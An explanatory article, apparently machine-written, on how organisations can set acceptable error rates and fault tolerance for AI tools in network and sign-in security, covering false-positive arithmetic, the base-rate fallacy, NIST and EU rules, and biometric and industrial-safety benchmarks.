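# Setting acceptable error rates and fault tolerance for AI in security and network infrastructure before deployment

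## What these systems decide and what counts as an error

Security and network teams use artificial intelligence (AI) to decide which traffic, devices, accounts and settings to trust. Most systems in use are machine-learning models, which engineers fit to records of past attacks and normal use so that they can estimate how likely a new event is to be hostile. Newer systems, called AI agents, use a language model to take a series of actions, such as editing firewall rules, towards a goal. Some of this software only alerts a person, but much of it now blocks connections or suspends accounts by itself within seconds.

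All such systems stop some legitimate people and let some attackers through, and a setting that reduces one kind of mistake usually increases the other. Before release, an organisation therefore has to decide how many wrong actions it will accept (its *error limit*). It also has to build the surrounding infrastructure to keep working acceptably when one component is wrong or broken (*fault tolerance*). Both tasks depend on knowing what the system decides and who suffers when it decides badly.

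### Four kinds of system

A web application firewall inspects each request to a website before the site receives it. Cloudflare's *WAF attack score* describes a machine learning model that scores every request from 1 (almost certainly malicious) to 99 (likely clean). Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, also runs fixed rules that match known attacks, and the model is meant to catch altered versions that those rules miss. Suppose a student on a database course types a line of SQL, the language for querying databases, into an answer box. Attackers put SQL into web forms to steal data, so the answer looks like an attack and the model scores it 18. The site's owner blocks any request that scores 20 or below, the starting threshold Cloudflare recommends, so the site never receives the student's answer. A score of 35 would have let it through. Cloudflare advises against blocking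 everything below 50 because scores from 21 to 50 can include legitimate requests.

Other tools, such as automatic attack disruption in Microsoft's Defender products, act on whole devices and accounts. Suppose a laptop starts encrypting shared files shortly after its owner's account signed in from an unusual place. The software combines these signals with others from email and applications into a single incident, then identifies the machines and accounts the attacker seems to control and cuts them off. It can disable the owner's account and isolate the laptop from the network, except for the connections investigators need. A milder action, "contain user", makes protected devices refuse the suspect identity while the account stays active. Security staff can reverse all of these actions. Such a tool makes far fewer decisions than a traffic filter, but each has greater consequences. If the encryption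 turns out to be a new backup program, somebody has lost a working day.

Sign-in systems assess whether the person typing a password is its owner. According to Microsoft's *Risk-based access policies*, its sign-in service, Entra, analyses hundreds of signals at each sign-in and produces a risk level. The customer's policy then determines whether to allow the sign-in, block it, or ask for a second proof of identity, such as a code on a phone. *Pump Up Password Security!* (Wiefling, Jørgensen and colleagues, 2022) studied an openly published method of calculating such a risk. For each feature of the sign-in, such as the network address or browser, the method divides how common the value is among all users by how common it is in this user's history. It then multiplies these ratios together, along with another ratio that compares how likely this user is to be a target with how often this user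 logs in.

Suppose a woman makes 90% of her logins from a home network that carries 0.01% of all users' logins. Logging in from that network multiplies her risk by about 0.0001. Logging in from a hotel network that carries 5% of all logins but only 1% of hers multiplies it by 5. The hotel login might raise her risk enough to require a second factor, and she gets in if she supplies it. Microsoft's *Configure and enable risk policies* warns that a user who has not registered a second factor beforehand stays blocked until an administrator steps in.

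Wiefling and colleagues studied data on 3.3 million users and 31.3 million login attempts at an online service of the telecoms company Telenor. The login system rarely asked legitimate users for more proof of identity, even when it blocked over 99% of modelled attacks in which the attacker had the right password and imitated part of the victim's usual circumstances.

The AI agent is the newest of the four systems and the least like a classifier. In *Scale Network Security beyond Human Limits*, Ranjit, Ramkumar and Kumar (2026) describe agents that their company, the firewall maker Palo Alto Networks, has added to its management console. In their example, an employee suddenly cannot reach an important application. The agent gathers evidence from identity records, device state, access policies, tunnels and routing, identifies a likely cause, and writes a plan with its reasons. Once a person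 approves the plan, the agent makes the change and checks whether access has returned. Customers can later let the agent do some low-risk tasks without approval. Check Point's *Agentic Network Security Orchestration* describes a similar arrangement, in which routine operations run automatically and high-impact changes go to a human. These are vendors' accounts of their own products, and Ranjit and colleagues give no figure for how often a plan is wrong.

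Agents also edit access rights. A Microsoft agent looks for users and applications added in the last 24 hours that no access policy covers, and drafts a policy for them. The draft starts in a mode that only reports what it would have done, and the agent changes an existing policy only after an administrator approves.

When an agent writes a faulty access rule, the error recurs every time the rule is applied. In an example from Cisco, an administrator asks in plain English for a policy that lets only doctors into the health-records system. If the resulting rule leaves out visiting surgeons, it blocks every connection they attempt until someone notices. If it relies on a staff group that includes outside contractors, an attacker with a contractor's password can get in.

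### Counting the errors

The basic measures all come from one table of counts. Suppose a sign-in system handles 100,000 attempts in a week and attackers make 1,000 of them.

| | Attack | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System flags or blocks it | 900 | 990 | 1,890 |
| System lets it through | 100 | 98,010 | 98,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

A *false positive* is a legitimate connection, user, message or device that the system treats as hostile; there are 990. A *false negative*, or missed attack, is a hostile one that the system treats as legitimate; there are 100. Four rates follow:

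- The *false-positive rate* is the share of all legitimate events that the system wrongly flags or blocks: 990 out of 99,000, or 1%.
- The *detection rate* is the share of all attacks that the system catches: 900 out of 1,000, or 90%. Machine-learning texts call it recall.
- *Precision* is the share of the system's flags or blocks that hit real attacks: 900 out of 1,890, or about 48%.
- The *base rate* is the share of all events that are attacks: 1,000 out of 100,000, or 1%.

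The false-positive rate and precision both reflect the same 990 wrongly stopped users, but the false-positive rate divides by all legitimate users, while precision divides by everyone the system stops. A system can therefore wrongly stop only one legitimate user in a hundred and still be wrong more than half the time it acts. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) caution in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* that this effect gets worse as attacks get rarer.

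It matters which error rate a vendor quotes. Microsoft states that its automatic containment actions maintain a "confidence level" of 99% or higher on production data, by which it means precision. If so, at most about one containment action in a hundred hits a legitimate target. The figure does not measure how many attacks the tool misses or what share of a customer's legitimate devices it cuts off in a year.

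The meanings of "false positive" and "false negative" depend on which outcome is called positive. Bursztein (2018), in *How to handle mistakes while using AI to block attacks*, discusses account recovery, where a system decides whether to give a person back a lost account. He treats a successful recovery as the positive outcome, so a hacker's break-in is a false positive and a refused owner is a false negative. From here on, "positive" always means that the system treated something as hostile, so the same break-in counts as a missed attack. Scoring scales also differ, with low scores indicating danger on Cloudflare's scale and high scores indicating it in the model that Wiefling and colleagues used.

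### Two meanings of "threshold"

A model that produces scores needs a rule for acting on them. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* explains this with a spam filter that scores one email at 0.51 and another at 0.99. With the threshold at 0.5, both go to the spam folder; at 0.95, only the second does. Raising the threshold sends fewer good emails to the spam folder but lets more spam through. This kind of threshold is a *score cut-off*, a setting inside the product.

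An *error limit*, by contrast, is the most errors an organisation has agreed to accept, stated as a rate or a count, such as "no more than 20 legitimate customers blocked per day". *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) calls this an "acceptance threshold" and argues that setting one is a judgement about how much harm is tolerable, which no measurement can settle. The EU's AI Act also uses "threshold" in this sense. Article 9(8) requires providers of high-risk systems to test them against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu).

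Using "threshold" for both the cut-off and the error limit causes problems, because the software needs only the cut-off to run. Somebody always sets the cut-off, often by keeping the vendor's default. The team can then truthfully say that the system has a threshold, and nobody notices that the organisation never decided how many wrong blocks it would accept.

The cut-off score also does not set an acceptable error rate. A rule that blocks scores of 20 and below might stop almost no legitimate visitors to a cookery site and a good many on the database course. Cloudflare sensibly tells customers to watch a new rule for the first few days and adjust it to suit their traffic, but they need a target error rate to adjust towards, and the product does not supply one. Cloudflare's *Challenge bad bots* notes that rules may vary with the customer's "tolerance for false positives" but gives no number.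 Microsoft has administrators pick high, medium or low under the heading "Choosing acceptable risk levels". That choice sets how suspicious a sign-in must look before the policy applies, but not how many staff the policy may lock out. The companies can hardly know how much harm a wrong block does to a particular customer, so the customer has to set the number.

The same cut-off can also have very different consequences, depending on the action it triggers. Under Tenable's configuration check *5.2.2.7 (L1) Enable Identity Protection sign-in risk policies*, a user whose sign-in is rated medium or high risk must provide a second factor. Under the stricter *5.2.2.8 (L2) Ensure 'sign-in risk' is blocked for medium and high risk*, the same sign-in is blocked. The model produces the same number of false positives in both cases, but a wrongly suspected employee loses half a minute in the first and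 access to work in the second. Anyone setting an error limit therefore has to specify both the acceptable error rate and the action the system will take.

Published figures about outcomes are harder to find than cut-offs. Microsoft's *Conditional Access Optimization Agent phased rollout* gives one. The rollout of a new access policy pauses if the policy blocks more than 10% of sign-ins during any phase. This is close to an error limit, but it also counts sign-ins the policy was right to block, and Microsoft, rather than the customer whose staff are affected, chose the figure.

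### Wrong judgements and broken software

The case of the student with the SQL answer was a *misjudgement*. The model worked as its engineers built it but was wrong about this case. Legitimate users also get locked out by a *component failure*, in which something around the model fails rather than the model itself.

An incident that affected Microsoft's customers in April 2025 looks like a clear example. In Office 365 for IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025), an administrator describes being locked out of Teams, Microsoft's chat and meetings program, on a Saturday morning. The sign-in log listed "leaked credentials" as the reason. Microsoft support told affected customers that it had discovered it was wrongly keeping copies of some users' refresh tokens, which keep a person signed in. Microsoft cancelled those tokens as a precaution, and the cancellation accidentally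 generated alerts that the users' credentials might have been compromised. The company had no sign that anyone had misused the tokens. TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* reports that other administrators had the same trouble. It is unclear why Microsoft dated the alerts to Sunday 20 April when the administrator's log showed his lockout on the Saturday.

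To the user who was locked out, this was a false positive like any other, but the cause matters a great deal to the people who have to prevent the next one. A better model would probably not have helped, because the evidence it received was false, and replaying old sign-ins through the model before release would not have revealed the problem. Component failures can also affect everyone at once, as when a faulty data file led to error pages on the websites of Cloudflare's customers (Cloudflare, 2025). Testing the model measures only its misjudgements. An error limit that counts locked-out users is a more honest promise because it covers both misjudgements and component failures.

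Designers have to choose in advance whether a component that cannot produce a decision will *fail open*, letting traffic through, or *fail closed*, stopping it. Failing open keeps the service running but lets attacks pass unchecked until someone repairs the fault, while failing closed blocks legitimate users along with attackers.

### Who bears the cost

A false positive first affects the person it stops, such as an employee who loses the use of a laptop or a customer whose payment fails. The operator, meaning the organisation that runs the system, then has to handle help desk calls and undo the action. A missed attack tends to affect the operator first, through the intrusion and the repair, and the people whose data it holds may learn much later that they were affected too. Many operators also buy their filtering from a supplier, so the supplier's errors affect both the operator and its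 users. When a filter turns shoppers away from an online shop, the shop loses the sale, and the shoppers had no say in where the cut-off was set.

Bursztein's two cases show how much the choice depends on these people. In account recovery, he considers a break-in unacceptable, so the system should favour refusing, even though some rightful owners will fail to get their accounts back. Gmail's filter favoured letting mail through, because users minded losing an important message far more than deleting a bit of spam. In 2018 it let 0.1% of spam into inboxes to keep the share of good mail wrongly sent to the spam folder at 0.05%.

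Operators can lock themselves out as well. Microsoft advises customers to exempt emergency administrator accounts from risk policies because a badly configured policy could otherwise lock out every administrator able to fix it.

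## What standards and laws require, and which of them give numbers

Security vendors publish a few limits of their own but mostly leave customers to decide how many wrong blocks they can tolerate. Official documents about AI mostly call for an organisation to choose its own limit, write it down and test against it. But two related fields have figures fixed in advance: sign-in by fingerprint or face, and the automatic shutdown of dangerous machinery. The conditions that make those figures possible hold only partly on a computer network.

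### The NIST framework

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released its *AI Risk Management Framework* in January 2023. NIST intends the framework for voluntary use, so it binds an operator only if a contract, a regulator or the operator's own policy requires it.

The chapter *Framing Risk* (NIST, 2023) defines risk tolerance as an organisation's readiness to bear risk in order to achieve its objectives. It states that NIST's framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance" because acceptable risk depends heavily on the application, and because laws, industry norms and an organisation's priorities all influence it. It says organisations should follow their sector's guidelines where these exist, and elsewhere "should define reasonable risk tolerance". A tolerance of no wrong blocks at all would probably not count as reasonable, since NIST also warns that trying to eliminate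 risk entirely can be counterproductive.

The same chapter concedes that where nobody has settled how to specify tolerance, a risk management framework may not yet be readily usable. This matters for network security because several of the framework's later steps compare something with the tolerance. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) lists those steps as outcomes an organisation should reach, and three of them bear directly on a decision to release:

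- MAP 1.5: the organisation determines and documents its risk tolerances.
- MEASURE 2.6: it demonstrates that the system is safe, that the risk left over after all safeguards (the *residual risk*) does not exceed the tolerance, and that the system can fail safely, particularly in situations beyond its knowledge limits.
- MANAGE 1.1: it determines whether the system achieves its purposes and whether deployment should proceed.

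Suppose a hospital wants to let a security tool isolate computers by itself. Its managers first examine the harm that errors could cause, including non-financial harm such as a nurse being unable to open a drug chart (MAP 3.2). They then record a limit of two wrongly isolated ward computers a month. A trial suggests the tool would wrongly isolate five. The remaining risk exceeds the tolerance, so the hospital does not release the tool on the wards, though it might restrict it to office computers and test again. If the managers had recorded only "a low tolerance for clinical disruption", someone could have argued that five was low and released the tool on the same evidence.

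The requirement to fail safely also does not specify whether the hospital's traffic filter should fail open or fail closed, and a general framework probably could not specify this for every user. NIST does recommend giving someone the responsibility and the means to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves inconsistently with its intended use (MANAGE 2.4).

NIST also advises organisations to test under conditions similar to those of deployment (MEASURE 2.3) and to document the risks they cannot measure (MEASURE 1.1). A common difficulty with third-party systems, according to NIST, is that the developer uses risk measures that do not match the buyer's, or does not disclose them. For example, the hospital's vendor might quote precision across all its customers when the hospital needs a count of its own ward computers.

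NIST is revising its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). According to a notice now attached to it, the White House told the agency in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. None of these changes concerns risk tolerance, so an operator can reasonably keep using the 2023 text, though NIST may change more than the White House requested. NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), last changed on 30 September 2026, still lists the framework.

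### Guidance for security teams and critical infrastructure

*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) fits security teams' needs more closely. It lists the 106 outcomes in NIST's general cybersecurity framework and adds remarks where AI changes something, with a separate column for AI that defends a network. The profile is voluntary guidance and still a preliminary draft.

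The draft's governance tables give no numerical values in their recommendations for defensive AI. They recommend measuring precision, recall (the detection rate) and how often people override the system. They also recommend making a person responsible for what the system does and clearly assigning responsibility for automated blocking. Policies should require human review to catch false positives and false negatives before anyone makes a risk decision. The organisation should also check regularly whether its defensive AI reduces false positives without starting to miss attacks.

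Megas and colleagues mention "confidence thresholds", which are score cut-offs for deciding whether an output is reliable enough to act on. A cut-off on scores does not limit how many employees a tool may lock out.

The draft drew more than 1,400 comments, and the revisions under discussion would move it further from fixed requirements. The draft had given each outcome a priority from 1 to 3. In its *Discussion Essay* (2026), prepared for a public session on 28 April, NIST said it would prefer to drop these levels because priorities differ between healthcare, retail and critical infrastructure, and a ranking could soon be out of date. Both reasons would apply more strongly to a fixed error rate. NIST also proposed new wording for outcomes where AI changes nothing, under which an ordinary security programme would be sufficient for AI systems "within the context of acceptable risk". The organisation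 would again have to decide what risk is acceptable.

Some of the feedback instead suggested agreeing on minimum standards in areas such as activity records, the privileges of AI agents, and tests that a system must pass after recovery. These would be a kind of pass mark, though not error rates, and NIST's preferred wording leaves them out.

A proposal from May may be more useful to an organisation trying to set an error limit, because it assigns roles, and without assigned roles a limit can easily end up with no one responsible for it. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) for the third session in the series favoured adding a list of roles to the profile. Developers build and test the model. Deployers decide how to use it in context and run the pilot. A governance role, which includes senior leaders and the board, holds legal responsibility for the organisation. Under this division, governance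 would presumably approve the error limit, using figures supplied by deployers.

NIST has also begun a profile, or version, of its AI framework for critical infrastructure such as power and water. Sheh and Stanley (2026) announced it on 7 April in *Concept Note*. Their examples include AI agents that respond to cyber incidents autonomously within tested and verified guardrails. They intend the profile to address the sector's need for deterministic behaviour (the same input always produces the same output), fail-safe operation and graceful degradation (losing functions gradually instead of collapsing). The two-page note gives no error figure. It does mention "verifiable performance guarantees" for AI that keeps systems such as power grids stable. Nobody can verify a guarantee without a stated level of performance, so the finished profile may at least have to describe how an operator arrives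 at one.

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) contains the most specific advice about errors. It comes from nine security agencies in seven countries, led by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its Australian counterpart. The guidance is also voluntary, and covers operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and turbines. The agencies advise operators to know what false positives and false negatives to expect, and how the false positives compare with the base rate of true positives. False alarms can cause unnecessary downtime and distract the people running the plant, who may then make mistakes.

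They also recommend that operators set thresholds for going back to non-AI systems when the AI's output falls below an acceptable level of performance or safety. Operators have to choose the numbers themselves. A water company might decide, for example, that after a certain number of false alarms in a week, its pumps return to fixed rules until engineers have found the cause.

The agencies' own worked example, a fictional plan to use AI to predict failures in an industrial generator, shows how easily an acceptable error rate can be left out. The plan calls for detecting potential failures 30 days ahead, reducing downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%, and limiting data collection to 80% of the network's bandwidth. But it requires only that false alarms be "rare", so two engineers could disagree about whether one false alarm a week meets the requirement.

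CISA and its partners are much firmer about safety decisions. They write that tools such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments, because AI systems can invent plausible falsehoods. They also advise limiting any AI's active control of equipment unless a human is involved. For an agent that can alter a plant's network, this advice probably matters more than any error rate, since it removes some decisions from the agent.

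### The EU's AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is binding law backed by fines. Its accuracy requirements apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. Article 15 requires these systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their life. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, must declare in the instructions for use the system's accuracy level and the metrics used to measure it. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, which the provider can achieve, for example, through backup and fail-safe plans.

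Together with the duty in Article 9(8) to test against thresholds defined beforehand, this requires the provider to set a number, but the Act sets no minimum beyond the word "appropriate". The choice of measure also matters, because accuracy alone can be misleading. In the earlier example of 100,000 sign-in attempts, the system classified 98,910 correctly, an accuracy of 98.9%, while a system that let everyone in, including all 1,000 attackers, would score 99%.

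Most network security products will probably never have to meet these requirements. Annex III, which lists high-risk uses, includes AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of "critical digital infrastructure", such as internet exchange points, domain name services, cloud computing and data centres. Recital 55, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes safety components as systems that directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure or the health and safety of people and property, such as fire alarm controls in cloud computing centres. It states that components intended solely for cybersecurity should not qualify, which excludes an AI firewall in a data centre.

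Recitals guide the interpretation of a law but do not create duties, and the word "solely" leaves some cases open. The exclusion looks clear for a tool that only filters hostile traffic. But an agent that blocks intruders and also manages the network carrying a data centre's fire alarms and cooling controls has more than a cybersecurity purpose, and its failure could endanger people. Its provider would be unwise to rely on the recital without legal advice.

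The start date for the high-risk duties has also been in dispute. The Act as adopted set 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to 2 December 2027 at the latest, partly because the technical standards meant to support the duties were late. A provider whose system falls under Annex III should take the date from the current consolidated text of the Act, because the original date may no longer apply.

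Operators of networks and data centres in the EU may have duties under the NIS2 Directive, the EU's general cybersecurity law. It requires "appropriate and proportionate" measures to manage security risks but sets no limit on how often a system may wrongly block legitimate activity.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, focuses more on how an organisation manages AI than on the product, and covers policies, responsibilities, risk assessments, and regular review. An organisation must set criteria for which risks are acceptable and define how it will verify and validate its AI systems. Adoption is voluntary, but outside auditors can certify an organisation against the standard, and customers may ask for the certificate. The standard contains no error rate, so a vendor that followed its own documented process can hold a valid certificate even if its product locks out far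 more people than a particular customer can tolerate.

### Limits for fingerprints and faces

NIST declines to prescribe a risk tolerance for AI in general, but it has set a maximum error rate for one kind of automated security decision. Its Special Publication 800-63B sets rules for signing in to US federal agencies' online services, and many private organisations follow it voluntarily. The current edition, SP 800-63B-4 from 2025, requires biometric sensors that recognise a fingerprint or a face to have a *false-match rate* of 1 in 10,000 or better, meaning that they may accept at most one in every 10,000 attempts by the wrong person. The previous edition, from 2017, allowed 1 in 1,000.

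A false match lets an impostor in, so it is the equivalent of a missed attack on a network. The new limit therefore amounts to requiring a 99.99% detection rate against the impostors in the test. If each attempt had an independent chance of success, a stranger who tried a stolen phone five times would get in about once in 200 cases under the old limit and about once in 2,000 under the new one. The false-match rate does not measure how often the sensor rejects the phone's owner, so a sensor that rejected everyone would meet the limit.

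The rule's figure is workable because it applies to what testers call a *zero-effort* impostor, someone who presents their own finger or face in place of the owner's. A laboratory can simulate this by comparing many people's fingerprints with one another and counting the matches. NIST treats the use of a silicone copy of the owner's finger separately, as a presentation attack.

NIST also accepts a fingerprint or face only together with a physical authenticator, such as the owner's phone or security key. A remote stranger whose fingerprint happens to match still lacks the phone, which limits the damage from the one error in 10,000. An operator of a network tool could similarly allow a higher error rate where a second check backs up the model.

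### Failure bands for industrial safety systems

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic systems that keep machinery safe, such as one that shuts down a chemical plant when the pressure gets too high. The standard itself is voluntary, but regulators and contracts often refer to it. It defines four *safety integrity levels* (SILs), each with two bands of permitted failure probabilities, one for systems that have to act no more than once a year and one for systems that act more often or continuously.

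| Level | Probability of failing when needed (rare demands) | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent or continuous demands) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

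Engineers work out the required SIL from the hazard. Suppose the pressure in a tank would reach a dangerous level once every 10 years, and the company decides it can tolerate a rupture once every 5,000 years. The shutdown system may then fail at most once in every 500 times it has to act (10 / 5,000 = 0.002), which falls in the SIL 2 band.

They then have to show that the equipment is good enough. Suppose the system depends on a valve that sticks unnoticed about once every 285 years, and that staff test it every year. When the valve sticks, it stays stuck for an average of about six months before a test reveals the fault. The chance that it is stuck at any given moment is therefore about 0.5 divided by 285, or one in 570, which is just within the limit. Testing every six months would halve that chance.

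Under IEC 61508, the company and its regulator still decide how many ruptures to tolerate, much as they do under NIST's AI framework. Unlike the NIST framework, IEC 61508 turns that decision into a figure for one component, which a supplier can design to and an assessor can check.

The calculation for the valve works for random hardware failures, such as corrosion or a worn-out part, but not for faults in design and software, which produce the same failure every time the triggering conditions arise. For these faults, the standard mainly prescribes careful development methods, which become stricter at higher levels. Its 2010 edition advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. A model that mistakes a new backup program for an attack will do so on every computer running the program, so the error is much more like a design fault than a stuck valve. Quoting a SIL for the model's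 judgement would therefore give a false impression of precision.

### Why network defence lacks such figures

There are agreed ways to test fingerprint sensors and shutdown valves, the things they deal with change slowly, and engineers know what a failure would do. Each of these advantages holds for some parts of network defence but not others.

There is no agreed test for attacks in general. "Attack" covers guessed passwords, stolen laptops and employees who copy files before they resign, and a vendor's 95% detection rate depends on which of these the vendor included in its test. NIST acknowledges that there is no consensus on robust ways to measure AI risk. Its more recent draft, released in August, offers a four-stage method for organisations to build their own evaluations, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). That may well give each organisation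 better tests, but it will not make two vendors' figures comparable, because it does not aim at a single common test.

Narrower cases are more promising. Tests of sign-in systems could use the password thief modelled by Wiefling and colleagues as the standard impostor, just as fingerprint tests use the zero-effort impostor. An operator can also define its own test for false positives without waiting for a standard. It can agree beforehand how to decide which events were legitimate, run a month of its own traffic through the model, and count how many legitimate events the model would have stopped. A buyer could write that test into a contract.

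A harder problem is that error rates in network security can change over time. People's fingerprints change little over the years, so a fingerprint sensor tested last year will face much the same fingers this year. Network traffic changes whenever a company installs new software or opens an office abroad, and attackers change their methods when the old ones stop working. An error rate measured in March may therefore be wrong by June, even if the model hasn't changed. CISA and its partners warn that models can lose accuracy as new data departs from the data they were trained on.

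Biometric sensors also face inventive attackers, but the false-match limit avoids that problem by counting only impostors who make no effort to fool the sensor. This suggests that a fixed limit is more realistic for false positives than for missed attacks, because most legitimate users are not trying to change how the model classifies them. Operators still have to watch for attackers who deliberately cause legitimate users to be blocked, for instance by making a rival's customers look hostile. The most stable setting is probably a factory network, where the same machines exchange the same few kinds of message for years. Operators of an office network or a public website would need to repeat their measurements much more often.

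The engineers at the chemical plant know that high pressure can burst the tank, and they can estimate how often the pressure will rise. A general-purpose security tool has no such single hazard, so no standards body could choose one acceptable rate for all its failures. Wrongly isolating a machine may take away a receptionist's laptop for an hour or stop a hospital's laboratory from reporting blood tests. A missed attack can be trivial or can shut a company for weeks.

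An individual operator is better placed to set a limit because it knows which machines it has and what each one does. Suppose a company decides it can tolerate losing its payments server to a false alarm once in two years, and its records show that about 50 harmless but suspicious-looking events affect that server each year. The tool would see about 100 such events in two years and could act wrongly on only one of them, so its limit for that server is about 1%. The shutdown system's limit of one in 500 came from the same calculation.

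## Calculating an error limit from traffic, attack frequency and cost

The 1% limit for the payments server came from counting the suspicious events that reach one machine. A filter that checks all of a company's traffic needs a similar calculation with larger numbers. Suppose a company's network handles 10 million connections a day and 100 of them are hostile. Its filter blocks 90% of the hostile connections, so it stops 90 a day and misses 10. The company has to decide how many of the 9,999,900 legitimate connections the filter may block by mistake.

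### From the false-positive rate to precision

A vendor offers the company a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which would mean about 10,000 false blocks a day. Only 90 of the roughly 10,090 daily blocks would stop an attack, so precision would be 0.9%.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the general relationship. Call the base rate *b*, the detection rate *d* and the false-positive rate *f*. The chance that a random connection is hostile and gets blocked is *d* × *b*. The chance that it is legitimate and gets blocked is *f* × (1 − *b*). Precision is the first as a share of the two together:

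precision = (*d* × *b*) / (*d* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

In the example, the formula multiplies the detection rate by *b*, which is 0.00001, and the false-positive rate by almost 1. So a perfect detection rate would raise precision only from 0.9% to 1.0%, while cutting the false-positive rate to a tenth would raise precision to 8.3%.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, used this argument to show that the false-positive rate is decisive when attacks are rare. The base-rate fallacy is ignoring how rare something is when interpreting a positive test. Axelsson imagined a small network that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions a day, each affecting about ten records, so the base rate is about 2 in 100,000. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds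 of its alarms to be real. With a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be real.

Axelsson assumed these attack frequencies because measured ones were hard to find. He also argued that staff will soon ignore all alarms if half of them are false, but his evidence came from power stations, paper mills and similar plants, since nobody had run the experiment in computer security. When a filter blocks traffic without human review, low precision harms the people it wrongly blocks rather than causing staff to ignore alarms.

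Arp and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published security papers, and 77% of those who replied agreed that the fallacy occurs frequently in the field. One way to commit it is to quote precision from a test set that contains a far higher proportion of attacks than real traffic does. If half the test connections were hostile, the vendor's filter would score a precision of 99.9%. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (Brabec, Komárek and colleagues, 2020) recommends measuring the detection rate and false-positive rate on the test set, then using the formula to calculate precision at the real base rate. This works as long as attacks and legitimate traffic each look the same in the test set as in deployment.

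In *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning*, Stamp (2022) tested models that detect attackers misusing legitimate Windows programs. Their average precision was 99.8% on the test data, but they produced far more false positives than Stamp expected on a live stream of commands from clients' computers. Stamp attributed this to the rarity of malicious commands.

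An operator will rarely know its own base rate exactly, so *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting precision over a plausible range. If the company thinks it faces between 20 and 500 hostile connections a day, the vendor's filter would have a precision between 0.2% and 4.3%, so the uncertainty hardly affects the conclusion. The same paper suggests checking only high-value decision points, where attacks make up a larger share of events. If 500,000 of the company's connections go to login pages and databases, and 80 of the 100 attacks are among them, filtering only those connections would produce 500 false blocks a day and a precision of about 13%, but would leave the other 20 attacks unchecked.

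### What published detectors achieve

Erbacher (2022) re-examined Axelsson's argument two decades later in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*. He found that most detectors that do not rely on known attack patterns had false-positive rates of around 1 in 100, with only rare exceptions as low as 1 in 1,000. In the running example, those rates would mean 100,000 and 10,000 false blocks a day.

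To show what such rates mean for staff, Erbacher considered a network that received 2.5 terabytes a day in 2011, or about 120 million packets (small units of data) an hour. A detector that wrongly flagged 0.37% of those packets would produce about 443,000 false alarms an hour. If each analyst could check 12 alarms an hour, checking them all would take about 37,000 analysts working at the same time.

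That number is almost certainly too high, because it treats each packet as a separate alarm. One misjudged download may contain thousands of packets, and an analyst could dismiss them all at once. Erbacher accepts that the problem is smaller for tools that judge whole sessions. Even if grouping cut the work to a thousandth of that, a single tool would still occupy 37 analysts per shift.

Many of the examples in his review came from the first pages of a Google Scholar search limited to around 2017, so it was not a full survey. He also found several incompatible definitions of "false alarm rate", including some that counted missed attacks, so a buyer should ask a vendor for the four raw counts behind any rate.

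Some newer detectors do much better on some data. *A Deployment-Oriented and Resource-Efficient Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Explainable DDoS Detection* (2026) tested a detector for attacks that flood industrial networks with traffic. Its combined model wrongly flagged 0.61% of benign samples in one dataset but only 5 out of 242,315, or about 0.002%, in another. The first rate would produce about two false alerts per second at the traffic speed of the researchers' test network. Because the two rates differ about 300-fold for the same design, neither is a safe prediction for a third network. *Reconstructing False Alarm and Detection Rates in Quantum Machine Learning* (2026) also warns against assuming that benchmark rates will hold in real deployments.

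Language models show similar swings. *HIDBench* (2026) tested several of them on records of activity inside computers. Average precision fell from 84% on an older collection of records to 24% on a harder one for one type of system, and from 78% to 7% for another. Newer models may well do better, but an operator would still need to measure them on its own traffic.

### Limits set by staff capacity and by precision

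The simplest way for the company to set its own limit is to base it on how many mistakes it can correct. Suppose its help desk can reverse 200 false blocks a day. Dividing 200 by 9,999,900 gives a maximum false-positive rate of 2 in 100,000, which is one-fiftieth of the rate the vendor offers. If the filter still catches 90 attacks, its precision is 90 out of 290, or 31%.

An average of exactly 200 false blocks a day would leave the help desk short of time on about half of all days. To allow for this kind of variation, *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of instant-payment fraud, sets its alert cut-off so that reviews would fill the time of five analysts, but assumes a team of six, who would be busy about 80% of the time. Aiming for 80% of the help desk's capacity would give the company a limit of 160 false blocks a day, or 1.6 in 100,000. The simulator's designers assumed the review time because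 they found no public figure, so the company should time its own staff.

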